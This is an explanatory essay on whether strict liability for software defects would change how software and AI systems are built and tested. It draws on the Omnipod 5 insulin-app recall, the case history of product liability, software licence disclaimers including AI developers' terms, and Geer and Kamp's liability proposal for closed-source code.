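# Would strict liability for software defects change how software and AI systems are built and tested?

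## What is strict liability, and how does it differ from negligence?

Under strict liability, people who cause harm must pay for it even if they were careful. Under negligence, they must pay only if they caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Both are part of tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, even if the two had no contract. Makers and sellers of physical goods in the United States and Europe have faced a form of strict liability for decades under product liability law. That law has mostly not covered software companies. Their licences leave the cost of defects with the user, and it has long been unclear whether a program counts as a product.

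### A missing decimal point

In 2023 the American company Insulet distributed an Android app to control its Omnipod 5 insulin pump, which people with type 1 diabetes wear on the body. The app has a calculator for the bolus, a single dose of insulin that the user requests. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, described the fault in a recall notice, *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*. If a user typed a dose below one unit without a zero in front, the calculator ignored the decimal point. Someone who typed ".2" saw a dose of 2 units, and someone who typed ".20" could see 20. The app then showed the figure again on a confirmation screen, but a user who missed the error there would receive ten to a hundred times the intended insulin, enough to cause severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) or death. The recall covered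 28,919 devices in the United States. The FDA listed two injuries and no deaths. Insulet released a corrected version on 7 December 2023, and after 20 December the app would not run without it.

Suppose a patient who took such an overdose sues Insulet for her hospital bills, lost wages and pain. She might base her claim on contract, negligence or strict liability, and her choice determines what she has to prove.

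To sue in contract, she must show that Insulet broke a promise. A seller's promise about the quality of its goods is called a warranty. It is express if the seller states it, and implied if the law reads it into the sale. Insulet's terms leave her very little basis for a warranty claim. Its *End User License Agreement*, dated January 2022, names the Omnipod 5 app but applies only outside the United States. It provides the software "as is", disclaims every implied warranty, excludes liability for personal injury, and caps direct damages at the price paid. Insulet's American licence, which covers its mobile apps in general, has nearly the same terms. Both licences also forbid customers to use the software in "safety-critical applications, including medical or life-support systems", which, read literally, prohibits using it to deliver insulin.

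These exclusions apply only as far as local law permits, and Insulet acknowledges in both documents that some jurisdictions restrict them. A court might therefore refuse to enforce the exclusion for personal injury. The patient might still have no rights under the contract, because a contract traditionally gives rights only to the people who made it. Insulet's system is for patients aged two and older, and when the patient is two, a parent clicks "accept", so the child may not be a party to the contract.

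Negligence does not require a contract and has four parts: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damages. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure certain people. A manufacturer owes one to the users of a product that would endanger them if carelessly made. A judge usually decides before trial whether a duty exists, and the jury decides the rest. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the patient would have to prove that Insulet was negligent in designing or supplying the app, that she was harmed, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, which is the causation requirement. Damages are the money the court would then award her.

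The hard part for her would be proving breach. A bug does not prove carelessness, since careful programmers also leave bugs behind. She would have to establish what a reasonable maker of insulin software does before release, which presumably includes testing doses that begin with a decimal point, and then show that Insulet did less. Insulet holds the test plans, bug reports and code, so she would need a lawyer to obtain them and an expert to interpret them. Insulet told customers in its *Medical Device Correction* (2023) that the handheld controllers it supplies itself, which ran version 1.0.91, did not have the problem. The faulty versions began at 1.1, so it looks as though somebody introduced the error in a later change and no test caught it. That would help her case, but a jury could still decide that the testing had been reasonable.

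Under strict product liability, the patient does not have to prove anything about how the app was tested. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) is the jury instruction for one version of this claim. She must still connect Insulet to the product and the product to her injury, but instead of negligence she must prove that the app did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. Strict liability removes only the need to prove carelessness. A court quoted in the commentary to the negligence instruction explains that a plaintiff must prove a defect under either theory, and in negligence must also prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the defect.

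Insulet could reply that she confirmed the dose herself. In California, a user's misuse completely defeats a strict liability claim only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury, and typing ".2" is hard to call unforeseeable. But a jury could find her partly at fault for not reading the confirmation screen and reduce her damages accordingly, so users still have a reason to be careful.

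Whether an app is a product is also an open question. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that software has features of both a product and a service, and that harm caused by a service usually leads to an inquiry into negligence. An app made to run a medical pump is probably easier to call a product than a chatbot on a website.

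### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability is one of two kinds of strict liability that matter for software and AI. The other covers abnormally dangerous activities, and the usual example is blasting. If a contractor clearing rock with explosives cracks the house next door, the contractor must pay for the damage, even after obtaining every permit and taking every precaution. The neighbour does not have to show that the explosives were faulty or that anyone made a mistake.

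American courts apply strict liability to only a small class of dangerous activities. They ask, roughly, whether the activity carries a high risk of serious harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and whether it is unusual for the place where it happens. Driving kills many people, but nearly everybody does it, so negligence governs most road accidents. The harm must also be of the kind that made the activity dangerous. For example, if a contractor's parked lorry rolls into a fence, having dynamite in the back does not make the contractor strictly liable.

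The rationale for the blasting rule is that care cannot remove the danger, and the people exposed to it are often strangers who gain nothing from the work. Whoever chooses to blast should therefore pay for the damage as part of the cost of the job. Product liability, by contrast, requires a defect in the product. A company that released a very hazardous system with no defects might owe nothing under product liability but a great deal under the blasting rule, which is why some scholars have proposed extending that rule to the most capable AI systems.

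### How product liability arose

The usual history of product liability begins with *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick at eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed, throwing him out. Buick had not inspected the wheel, which it had bought from a company that had already supplied it with eighty thousand wheels and no known failures. Because MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. The Court of Appeals of New York disagreed. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a car with a bad wheel will predictably hurt people and that Buick knew the dealer would not be the one riding in it, so its duty to make the car carefully came from the law and not from any contract. Buick's liability was still based on negligence, because a reasonable inspection would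 have revealed the bad wood.

*A Revisionist History of Products Liability* shows that between 1850 and 1916, American state appellate courts consistently allowed people to sue the makers of products that had injured them, regardless of who had bought the products. Only a small minority of courts required a contract between the injured person and the maker. The account taught to generations of law students, that only direct buyers could sue manufacturers before 1916, is therefore largely a myth. Injured people did have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, and the real change in the twentieth century was the removal of that requirement.

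Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting Coca-Cola into a restaurant refrigerator when a bottle exploded in her hand and cut it deeply. She could not identify anything the bottling company had done wrong, and a colleague had thrown the pieces away. An engineer from the glass manufacturer testified that the manufacturer tested about one in every 600 new bottles at 450 pounds per square inch, compared with a normal pressure below 50, and that the tests were "pretty near" infallible. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court of California upheld her award. It reasoned that sound bottles do not explode when people handle them carefully and that good tests were available, so the jury could infer that somebody at the bottling company had been careless, even though the company had offered evidence of considerable precautions.

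Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the reasoning behind it "needlessly circuitous". He argued that if a jury may find negligence however much care the company proves, the company is already liable without negligence, and the court should say so. He gave several reasons for stating the rule openly. Manufacturers, unlike the public, can foresee hazards and stop them from recurring. An injury may ruin the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers through the price. And an injured person cannot easily reconstruct what happened inside a factory whose methods are often trade secrets. Traynor based the rule on the implied warranty that goods are safe, which courts had treated as part of the contract of sale, and he separated that warranty from contract law. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld (2003), in a chapter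 titled *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, credits this step with helping to bring about the wide adoption of strict product liability.

None of the other judges joined that opinion, but nineteen years later Traynor wrote for a unanimous court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had given notice of his claim too late under the law of sales, because he had waited more than ten months. The court held that this rule was made for merchants and did not apply to an injured consumer suing a company he had never dealt with. It also announced that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it markets an article knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in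 the article injures someone. The stated purpose was to place the cost of injuries on manufacturers instead of on people "powerless to protect themselves". Greenman hardly needed the new rule, because the court accepted that a jury could have found the manufacturer negligent. His experts had testified that the screws were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident.

Europe adopted a similar rule by legislation. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, had shown how hard it was for victims to get compensation when they had to prove fault. The preamble to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) states that differences between national liability laws distorted competition and hindered trade within the common market, and that liability without fault was the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly.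 Under Article 4, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 12 prevents the producer from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, so an exclusion like Insulet's would have no effect on a claim under the directive. The 1985 definition of a product covers movable goods and electricity but does not mention software. A 2024 directive includes software for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

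### Why a failure is not enough

Under strict liability, the consumer has to prove that the product was defective and therefore unreasonably dangerous. Greenman had to prove a defect, and so does every claimant under the European directive. People often think, mistakenly, that the seller pays whenever the product goes wrong. *The Strict Liability vs. Negligence Debate*, a Stanford University student project from the 1990s, makes this mistake about software when it says the plaintiff need only show "that the product failed", although the same page quotes the correct rule from a law journal.

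A defect, in this sense, is a flaw that makes a product less safe than the law entitles people to expect. Most bugs don't meet that definition. A misspelled menu in the Omnipod app, for example, would endanger nobody. A spreadsheet that crashes and destroys a week's accounts does real damage, but the 1985 directive covers death, personal injury and harm to private property, and American courts usually leave purely financial loss to contract law.

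Accidents can also happen without any defect. If a patient using the corrected app types 20 when she means 2, and confirms it, the app delivers the dose she requested, and Insulet would probably owe her nothing. Releasing a correction also doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, because under Article 6 of the directive, a product does not become defective merely because a better one comes out later. This rule matters for software because companies release new versions every few weeks.

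A European producer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. California has a similar limit for claims about missing warnings. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the risk must have been known or knowable when the company sold the product. Such a defence would be weak for Insulet, because anyone who typed ".2" into the calculator would have discovered the fault.

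The strictness of the rule also depends on the kind of defect. It is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item comes out wrong, such as a weak bottle in a sound batch. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025) requires the claimant to show that the flaw was there when the product left the defendant, and the quality of the defendant's inspections is irrelevant. A design defect affects every copy, and a court often has to ask whether the company should have designed the product differently. Gabison and Xian note that this can resemble an inquiry into negligence, and one California court went further, saying that in design cases "the claims merge".

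This matters for software because a company normally ships identical code to everyone. The FDA attributed the Omnipod fault to software design. If courts treat most coding errors that way, and judge them by weighing a design's risks against its benefits, strict liability may be less strict for software companies than its name suggests. It would still differ from negligence in some cases. When ordinary users can form their own view of how safe a product should be, California law does not let the manufacturer defend its design with expert evidence about risks and benefits. The patient who typed ".2" would have a good argument that this rule applies to her case.

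## How do software licences leave the loss with the user?

A software licence is the copyright owner's permission to copy and use a program. Suppliers usually add other terms, a few of which determine who bears the loss when the program fails. Insulet's "as is" clause and its cap on liability at the price paid are ordinary examples. The law professor Michael Scott wrote in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* (2008) that software vendors had traditionally refused responsibility for the security of their products and used American commercial law to shift the risk to their customers.

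### What the clauses do

*The MIT License*, the licence Timberline Software used in 1993 and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* all leave most of the loss with the user, through much the same clauses. Open-source developers often release their code under the MIT licence, which the Open Source Initiative publishes. It is only a few paragraphs long and lets anyone copy, change and sell the code for free. Commercial licences are longer. Timberline, an Oregon company that made software for preparing construction bids, printed its licence on every diskette pouch it shipped in 1993, and the Supreme Court of Washington quoted it at length in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000). Businesses that build on the AI company Anthropic's models accept its *Commercial Terms of Service*.

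"As is" means that the buyer takes the product with whatever faults it has. Without those words, American law could imply two warranties. The warranty of merchantability means that the goods will do the ordinary job of goods of their kind. The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the buyer relies on the seller to choose something suitable for a need the seller knows about. The MIT licence and Anthropic's terms both say "as is" and disclaim these two warranties by name. Anthropic also declines to promise that its models' answers are accurate or complete. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement gives business customers slightly more, promising that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. That promise probably helps little with a wrong answer if the documentation warns that answers may be wrong.

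The next clause excludes consequential loss. If a program does not work, the direct loss is roughly what the buyer paid for it. The consequential loss is the further loss the failure causes, such as cancelled sales or idle staff, and for business software it can be hundreds of times larger. Anthropic's exclusion lists lost profits, revenue and data. Timberline's covered "damages of any type", and the MIT licence excludes liability for any claim.

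A liability cap then limits any liability that remains after the exclusion. Timberline's cap was the licence fee. Anthropic's cap is the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and it limits the customer's liability as well as Anthropic's. For individuals outside Europe who use ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap OpenAI's liability at twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who uses the free version could therefore recover no more than $100.

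Many suppliers also require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Anthropic sends disputes to a single arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin, and its customers give up the right to join a class action. OpenAI's individual users also give up class actions, though they can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account and can still use small claims court. Class actions matter for software because one bug can cost many people a small amount each, and hardly anyone would sue alone to recover $100.

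These exclusions reach beyond contract claims. The MIT licence excludes liability in "contract, tort or otherwise", Timberline's licence mentioned negligence and "strict tort", and Anthropic's limits apply to "strict product liability". If a legislature made software companies strictly liable for all the losses their defects cause but still allowed such clauses, the companies could exclude the new liability in their contracts with customers. European product liability law forbids companies from excluding their liability in this way.

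### Why American courts enforce them

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that nearly every American state has enacted. Article 2 covers sales of goods, and courts often apply it to software licences as well. New York's version of section 2-316, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (New York State Senate, 2014), requires a written disclaimer of merchantability to be conspicuous and to use the word "merchantability", which is why so many licences print the disclaimer in capital letters. Phrases like "as is" normally exclude all the implied warranties by themselves.

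Section 2-719, in the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, lets the parties limit the buyer to a refund or a repair. They may also exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court should not enforce it. An exclusion for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but an exclusion for commercial loss is not.

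Buyers have argued that they never agreed to the terms, because they saw them only after paying. The leading answer is *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. ProCD had spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, and it sold a consumer edition on CD-ROM for about $150. The box said that it contained a licence, which also appeared on screen and allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the discs and resold the data over the internet.

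Judge Frank Easterbrook held that the licence bound Zeidenberg, who could have returned the discs for a refund after reading it. He compared software to insurance and airline tickets, where people also pay first and get the detailed terms later. If the terms inside the box had no effect, he added, a seller would end up making a broad warranty and paying consequential damages, which "would drive prices through the ceiling". The decision did not depend on this remark, because the dispute was over a restriction on use and nobody had argued that the licence's terms were unfair.

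The Washington court did have to rule on a liability cap. Mortenson, a national construction contractor, ordered eight copies of Timberline's bidding program in July 1993 and used it that December to bid for work at a Seattle medical centre. The program displayed the same error message 19 times on the day of the bid, but Mortenson submitted the figure anyway, won the job, and then found its bid was about $1.95 million too low. An internal Timberline memorandum from May 1993, before Mortenson's order, was disclosed during the lawsuit. It reported a bug causing "two rather obscure problems". Timberline had apparently sent a newer version to some of the other customers who had encountered the bug.

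The court enforced the cap. It accepted for the sake of argument that nobody at Mortenson had read the licence, but held that Mortenson had agreed to it by using the software. It also rejected the claim that the clause was unconscionable, because the clause was in capitals on every pouch, Mortenson was an experienced buyer that had used Timberline's software for years, and such clauses exist to allocate the risk of faults that appear later. Justice Sanders dissented, arguing that the parties made their contract when Timberline's dealer signed Mortenson's purchase order, which contained no cap. He considered the licence that arrived afterwards only a proposal to change the deal, and thought a trial should decide whether Mortenson had accepted it. An earlier federal case had reached a result similar to his for a software reseller, but the majority distinguished it, partly because the reseller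 had twice refused to sign the vendor's terms.

### Why tort law rarely helps

The economic loss rule usually prevents a user who cannot win in contract from suing in negligence or strict liability for purely financial losses. This chiefly American rule limits tort law to injuries to people and damage to other property, and leaves financial loss from a defective product to the contract. The New Republic's *We Need Strict Laws If We Want More Secure Software* traces the reasoning to a 1986 decision of the US Supreme Court, *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval*. The Court relied on the same loss-spreading argument as Traynor for injuries, but reasoned that a business that fears losing money can bargain for a better warranty or pay less for a worse one.

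The rule applies even if the seller knew about the bug. In 2000 a Texas court held that it barred negligence claims by Hou-Tex, an oil and gas company, which complained that a software company had neither told it about a bug nor fixed it. The New Republic objects that ordinary users have nothing like the bargaining power that the Supreme Court assumed. That is plainly true of someone clicking through the terms of an app, but less convincing for a company like Mortenson.

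An invented example shows how the barriers combine. A wholesaler pays $10,000 for a year's licence to a program that takes orders from shops. A bug deletes a batch of orders, the shops buy elsewhere, and the wholesaler loses $2 million in profit. Under the licence, the vendor supplies the program "as is", excludes consequential loss and caps its liability at the fees paid.

The wholesaler must first prove that the vendor broke a promise. The licence disclaims the implied warranties, but suppose the vendor stated in the contract that the program would never lose an order. That statement is an express warranty, which a general disclaimer cannot easily cancel under section 2-316, so the wholesaler can prove a breach. However, its lost profits are consequential loss, which the licence excludes. It can recover only its direct loss, which is at most about what it paid for the program. Even if a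 court classed the lost profits as direct loss, the cap would limit the award to $10,000. The wholesaler would then bear $1.99 million, or 99.5% of the loss, and its lawyers would probably cost more than the award.

A tort claim would normally fail under the economic loss rule, because the bug injured nobody and damaged no physical property. The wholesaler could argue that the deleted records were its property, but the law is unsettled on how far data counts as property for this purpose. If the bug had instead overheated a machine and burned down the warehouse, the economic loss rule would not bar the claim, but the licence's liability cap might still apply if it covered tort claims. If the fire had also burned the shop next door, the shop's owner could sue the vendor for the full damage, having never agreed to the licence.

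Users of free services can also have difficulty suing because they have not paid for security. After hackers posted 6.5 million scrambled LinkedIn passwords, a federal court in California dismissed the users' class action, partly because they had not adequately alleged paying anything for security. LinkedIn's privacy policy was the same for free and paying members.

### Where the terms stop working

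The clearest limit on these licences is personal injury. In addition to the presumption in section 2-719, American courts generally do not let a manufacturer use a contract to escape strict product liability to an injured consumer. A licence can therefore protect a spreadsheet's seller much more than it can protect Insulet, whose products can injure users.

A seller that lies about its product usually cannot use a disclaimer or cap to escape a fraud claim. Many states also refuse to enforce a cap against gross negligence, which is an extreme lack of care. OpenAI's business agreement exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct from its liability limits. A customer with a very large loss therefore has reason to allege gross negligence, as Delta Air Lines did against the security company CrowdStrike after the July 2024 outage.

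Section 2-719 also makes an exception when a limited remedy fails "of its essential purpose". The Association of Corporate Counsel says this most often happens when a seller promises only to repair or replace the product and then cannot make it work. The buyer may then claim the code's ordinary remedies, including consequential damages. Sellers have written contract terms to avoid this exception. Anthropic's limits, for example, apply even if the customer's remedies fail of their essential purpose. Courts have disagreed about whether a separate exclusion of consequential loss still applies after the limited remedy fails.

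Courts can also reject an arbitration clause as unreasonable. A New York court struck down a computer seller's clause that required customers to use a French arbitration company and pay $4,000 in advance, half of it non-refundable.

Consumers in Europe have stronger rights. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, and the seller cannot exclude that duty. An EU directive of 2019 gives consumers remedies for faulty digital content and services, including many supplied in exchange for personal data instead of money. OpenAI has separate terms for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. British law also gives businesses some protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier using its own standard terms must normally show that a limit on its liability is reasonable.

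### The dispute over known bugs

In 2009 the American Law Institute, a private organisation that drafts legal rules for courts to adopt, tried to change the result in cases like Mortenson's. Its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* included a warranty that paid-for software contained "no material hidden defects of which the transferor was aware". An article of the same name in *Communications of the ACM*, by the two drafters, Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke, explains the terms. A defect was material if it amounted to a serious breach of the contract. It was hidden if the seller knew of it and the testing that a user had done or should have done would not reveal it. Sellers could avoid liability by describing the defect clearly enough for a reasonable user to understand it, but they could not disclaim the warranty, according to *Microsoft, Linux Foundation Find Common Ground*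 in the trade magazine CRN.

Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, usually opponents, sent the institute a joint letter on 14 May 2009. The letter asked for a delay "to allow for wider consultation with affected parties" (The Register, *Linux group, Microsoft form unholy alliance against US lawyers*, 2009). In *Different Business Models, Common Concerns* (2009), Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Horacio Gutierrez, argued that parts of the draft did not reflect existing law and could disrupt a well-functioning market. The Linux Foundation (2009) predicted that a great deal of unnecessary litigation would discourage people from sharing technology. According to CIO's *New software contract principles prompt worries*, vendors and trade associations feared crushing claims because all software has bugs.

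Hillman and O'Rourke replied that the law already punished fraudulent concealment and that a seller who hid nothing had little to fear. Cem Kaner (2009), a software tester and lawyer who had helped to write the text, added in *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts approved* that it exempted open-source software from the disclosure rule. If so, the Linux Foundation's main worry was largely misplaced. The institute adopted the Principles on 19 May without the delay, but they are not law and bind nobody unless a court chooses to apply them.

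The warranty might have helped Mortenson, because Timberline had described the bug in writing about seven weeks before the order. Mortenson would still have had to show that the defect was material and that reasonable testing would not have revealed it. But the warranty would not cover bugs the seller had not discovered, and a reader asked Kaner whether companies would stop testing in order to stay ignorant. Kaner thought this would ruin them, because their products would fail in the market, employees would testify about any cover-up, and customer complaints would soon give the company the knowledge it had avoided. The warranty would still not help the customers whose losses prompted the first complaints. Kaner acknowledged a tougher alternative, which was to make companies pay for serious errors whether or not they knew of them.

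### How AI developers pass on the risk

AI developers' terms give deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to use, most of the responsibility for checking what the system produces. Anthropic requires its business customers to judge whether an answer suits their purpose, decide whether a person should review it, and warn their own users to check factual statements before relying on them. OpenAI makes business customers "solely responsible" for all use of its models' output. Individuals who use ChatGPT agree not to use output about a person for important decisions on matters such as credit, employment or medical care.

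Indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's liability, shift more of the risk to the user. Suppose a pharmacy builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models under the May 2025 agreement, and the chatbot tells a customer to take a dangerous dose. The customer, who has accepted no terms from OpenAI, sues both companies. If OpenAI loses, the pharmacy must reimburse it for the damages and its legal fees, because the claim relates to the pharmacy's own application. The agreement doesn't cap that reimbursement, but if the pharmacy itself sues OpenAI over the bad answer, it can normally recover no more than it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months.

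Anthropic requires less of its customers. They must cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its rules, so a pharmacy that followed the rules might owe nothing. But every answer responds to an input, so a claim about an answer could still count as related to one.

Developers might not bear the final cost of a law that made them strictly liable to injured third parties. The injured person could collect from the developer, but the developer could then recover the money from the deployer through an indemnity clause in their contract, unless the law also restricted such clauses or the deployer could not pay.

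Both developers promise to defend paying customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property rights, and neither caps its liability under that promise. OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude features still being tested from this protection. The uncapped promise suggests that a liability cap is a commercial choice, and that AI companies will drop it for a risk that worries enough of their customers.

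### The sellers' case for these terms

Sellers argue first that their terms keep prices low. Easterbrook treated the terms as part of the product, like the number of telephone directories on the disc, and reasoned that if a court improved them for one buyer, everyone afterwards would pay more. The problem is worse when customers have very different amounts at stake. Suppose the wholesaler's vendor also licenses its program to thousands of corner shops at the same price. If the vendor had to cover everybody's lost profits, the shops would pay more so that the wholesaler could have $2 million of protection. Free software has no price to raise, and a volunteer who faced such claims would probably stop publishing code.

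A seller also cannot foresee every use. The same spreadsheet may hold a shopping list or a bank's trading positions, and a general-purpose AI model has an even wider range of uses. The Uniform Commercial Code weakens this argument because it already limits consequential damages to losses that the seller had reason to expect when it made the contract. The argument is also weak for specialised products. Timberline's program calculated construction bids, so a wrong bid was the most predictable harm it could do.

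The sellers' best argument is that a business buyer such as the wholesaler knows what a day's orders are worth and the vendor does not, so the buyer is better placed to keep backups, buy insurance or negotiate a higher cap. Some buyers do have bargaining power. The reseller in the earlier federal case twice refused to sign the vendor's terms, and the vendor kept supplying it. But Hillman and O'Rourke, defending another part of the Principles, pointed out that many firms are too small to hire lawyers to negotiate complicated terms and have more in common with consumers than with large companies. Even a large buyer needs some idea of how likely the software is to fail before it can insure or bargain sensibly, and Mortenson did not know about the bug that Timberline had already recorded.

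## Why should sellers of closed-source software be the ones who pay?

Programmers write software in source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler then converts it into machine instructions, which even experts find hard to read. Sellers of closed-source software supply only the machine instructions, so customers cannot search the source code for bugs before relying on a program or fix the bugs that turn up later. Some security specialists argue that a seller who withholds the source code should pay when the program fails.

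### Geer and Kamp's proposal

Dan Geer made this argument in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014), a speech to the Black Hat security conference that August. In it he presented a "strawman proposal" that he credited to himself and the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp. Geer was then chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests in technology for the CIA.

The proposal has three clauses. Clause 0 leaves deliberate damage to the criminal law. Under Clause 1, a seller owes at most a refund if it supplies complete source code from which the customer can build the program, with a licence that lets the customer disable any part of it. Under Clause 2, every other seller is liable for whatever damage its software causes in normal use.

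Clause 1 requires less than an open-source licence does, and open-source software already meets its conditions. The seller must list the components it took from others and let customers switch off any part they don't trust. It doesn't have to let them change how the program works or pass copies on. The refund limit applies even if the customer never reads the code.

In Geer's example of normal use, a salesperson from a long-standing supplier brings product documentation on a USB stick. When the customer copies the files, the computer joins a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) or sends the customer's credit card number abroad. Geer would call the operating system defective and make its seller pay. Much of that loss would be financial, so Clause 2 would have to override the economic loss rule and the exclusions in the seller's licence. The proposal is less clear on whether the customer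 would have to prove a defect. The clause mentions only damage, but Geer described it as normal product liability, like a carmaker's, and left the details to legislatures and courts. Sellers would have up to five years to prepare.

Geer had earlier held nearly the opposite view. *Bad Code* (Chong, 2013) recounts that he thought users should bear the cost of insecure software, because making manufacturers responsible would require a regulator like the FDA to set standards for code. His 2014 proposal instead gives sellers a choice between two rules. Geer later told the Internet Society in an interview that he had seen no concrete progress on his recommendations, only wider recognition that somebody had to act.

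### Can only the seller inspect and repair closed code?

Geer did not set the argument out formally, but it seems to rest on three premises:

1. Only the seller can inspect closed code.
2. Only the seller can repair it.
3. Whoever withholds the means of self-protection should bear the resulting loss.

Skilled outsiders can find flaws in closed programs by feeding them unusual inputs or working backwards from the machine instructions, and AI tools now help them. But a customer choosing accounting software can't do this, and Chong points out that hidden security flaws tend to surface only after a program has become popular, when people already depend on it. The seller also has the bug reports, such as the memorandum that Mortenson saw only after suing Timberline. This makes negligence hard for an outsider to prove, as Traynor observed of factories, and is a reason to prefer strict liability.

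Even a seller with the source code cannot find every bug. Chong cites a Carnegie Mellon University estimate of 20 to 30 bugs per 1,000 lines of commercial code. Windows XP had at least 40 million lines, which would imply 800,000 to 1.2 million bugs. Access to the source code is therefore a good reason to charge sellers for bugs that a competent search would have found, such as buffer overflows, which Chong calls entirely preventable. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than it has reserved space for, which may let an attacker take control. If no feasible search would have found the bug, charging the seller needs a different justification, such as Traynor's point that a manufacturer can spread the loss through its prices.

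Only the seller can write a proper fix for closed code, but customers often have to install it, so both have some control over the risk once a fix is out. Many customers don't install fixes. Chong cites a 2012 survey of about 350,000 people, commissioned by Skype, in which 40% of adults did not update their software when prompted. The internet worms Code Red and SQL Slammer both exploited flaws that already had fixes.

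*Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 123 works on liability for insecure software. Forty of them discussed whether the law should take account of the user's conduct, such as failing to install a fix. Nine endorsed the idea and two criticised it. A court could account for such conduct by reducing the damages, as a jury might for the patient who did not read the Omnipod confirmation screen.

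Some sellers can't repair their own products. Geer claimed that makers of cheap home routers could no longer rebuild the routers' software from source, and cited a colleague's measurement that the code was four to five years old on average. That hardly excuses the makers, who could have kept the ability to issue fixes. Elsewhere in the speech, Geer proposed that a company that abandons a program should have to open its source so that others can maintain it.

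### Does access to the code make the user responsible?

The third premise is moral, and it is plausible in simple cases. If a landlord keeps the only key to the boiler room and the boiler floods a flat, the tenant, who could not reach the valve, should not have to pay. A software seller may reply that it has good commercial reasons for secrecy and that customers accept the secrecy when they buy. But a customer who cannot examine the code has little idea how much risk they are taking on.

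Giving buyers the source code is not enough reason to exempt a seller from liability. Chong argues that open-source software gives users "both the cake and the recipe" and so makes them responsible for it. A reader had already answered this argument in a comment on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog post *Software Liabilities and Free Software* (2008). Car buyers are free to dismantle or crash their cars, but the law still makes the manufacturer pay for defects, because testing the design once costs the manufacturer less than it would cost every buyer to test it.

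The *Greenman* rule supports the same conclusion, since it applies when a manufacturer knows that people will not inspect its product, and hardly anyone who installs open-source software inspects it. Chong also describes ordinary users as too ill-informed to protect themselves from bad code, and being able to read the code seems unlikely to change that.

Clause 1 has a more serious problem with injuries. Read literally, it means that if Insulet published the source code of the Omnipod app, it would owe a patient injured by an overdose only a refund of the price. Patients would therefore lose rights that a licence generally cannot exclude. Strangers would get nothing. The owner of a website attacked by a botnet, for example, never received the source code of the hijacked machines and paid no price that a seller could refund. The clause would be easier to defend if it covered only the financial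 losses of customers who had received the code.

### Objections from practice

Few customers can read source code, and a small shop will not hire someone to audit the software in its till. Defenders of open code reply that one capable reader can warn everybody else. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) recounts how this happened with XZ Utils, a compression tool found on hundreds of millions of computers and maintained by a single unpaid volunteer. Someone using the name JiaT75 spent about two years gaining his trust, took over much of the work, and in February 2024 added a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. Another developer, Andres Freund, noticed the backdoor before it had spread widely.

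Choi attributes the escape partly to luck, and cites an industry report that found that only 11% of open-source projects were actively maintained. Publishing source code evidently lets a stranger find a flaw, but for most projects nobody may be looking. The defenders' reply is more convincing for popular programs and for large customers with their own engineers.

A seller might also publish its code to escape liability. Geer and Kamp would not have minded much, since they preferred users to protect themselves. A token release would not qualify, because the code has to be complete and buildable. Geer expected "some nasty surprises" as badly written code became public, and fear of embarrassment might make a company clean up its code first. But a company whose customers cannot judge code would feel little of this pressure, and Clause 1 would remove its financial reason to test. Publishing would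 also let competitors study the code, even though copyright stopped them from copying it. Companies whose code is their main asset would probably keep it closed and accept the liability.

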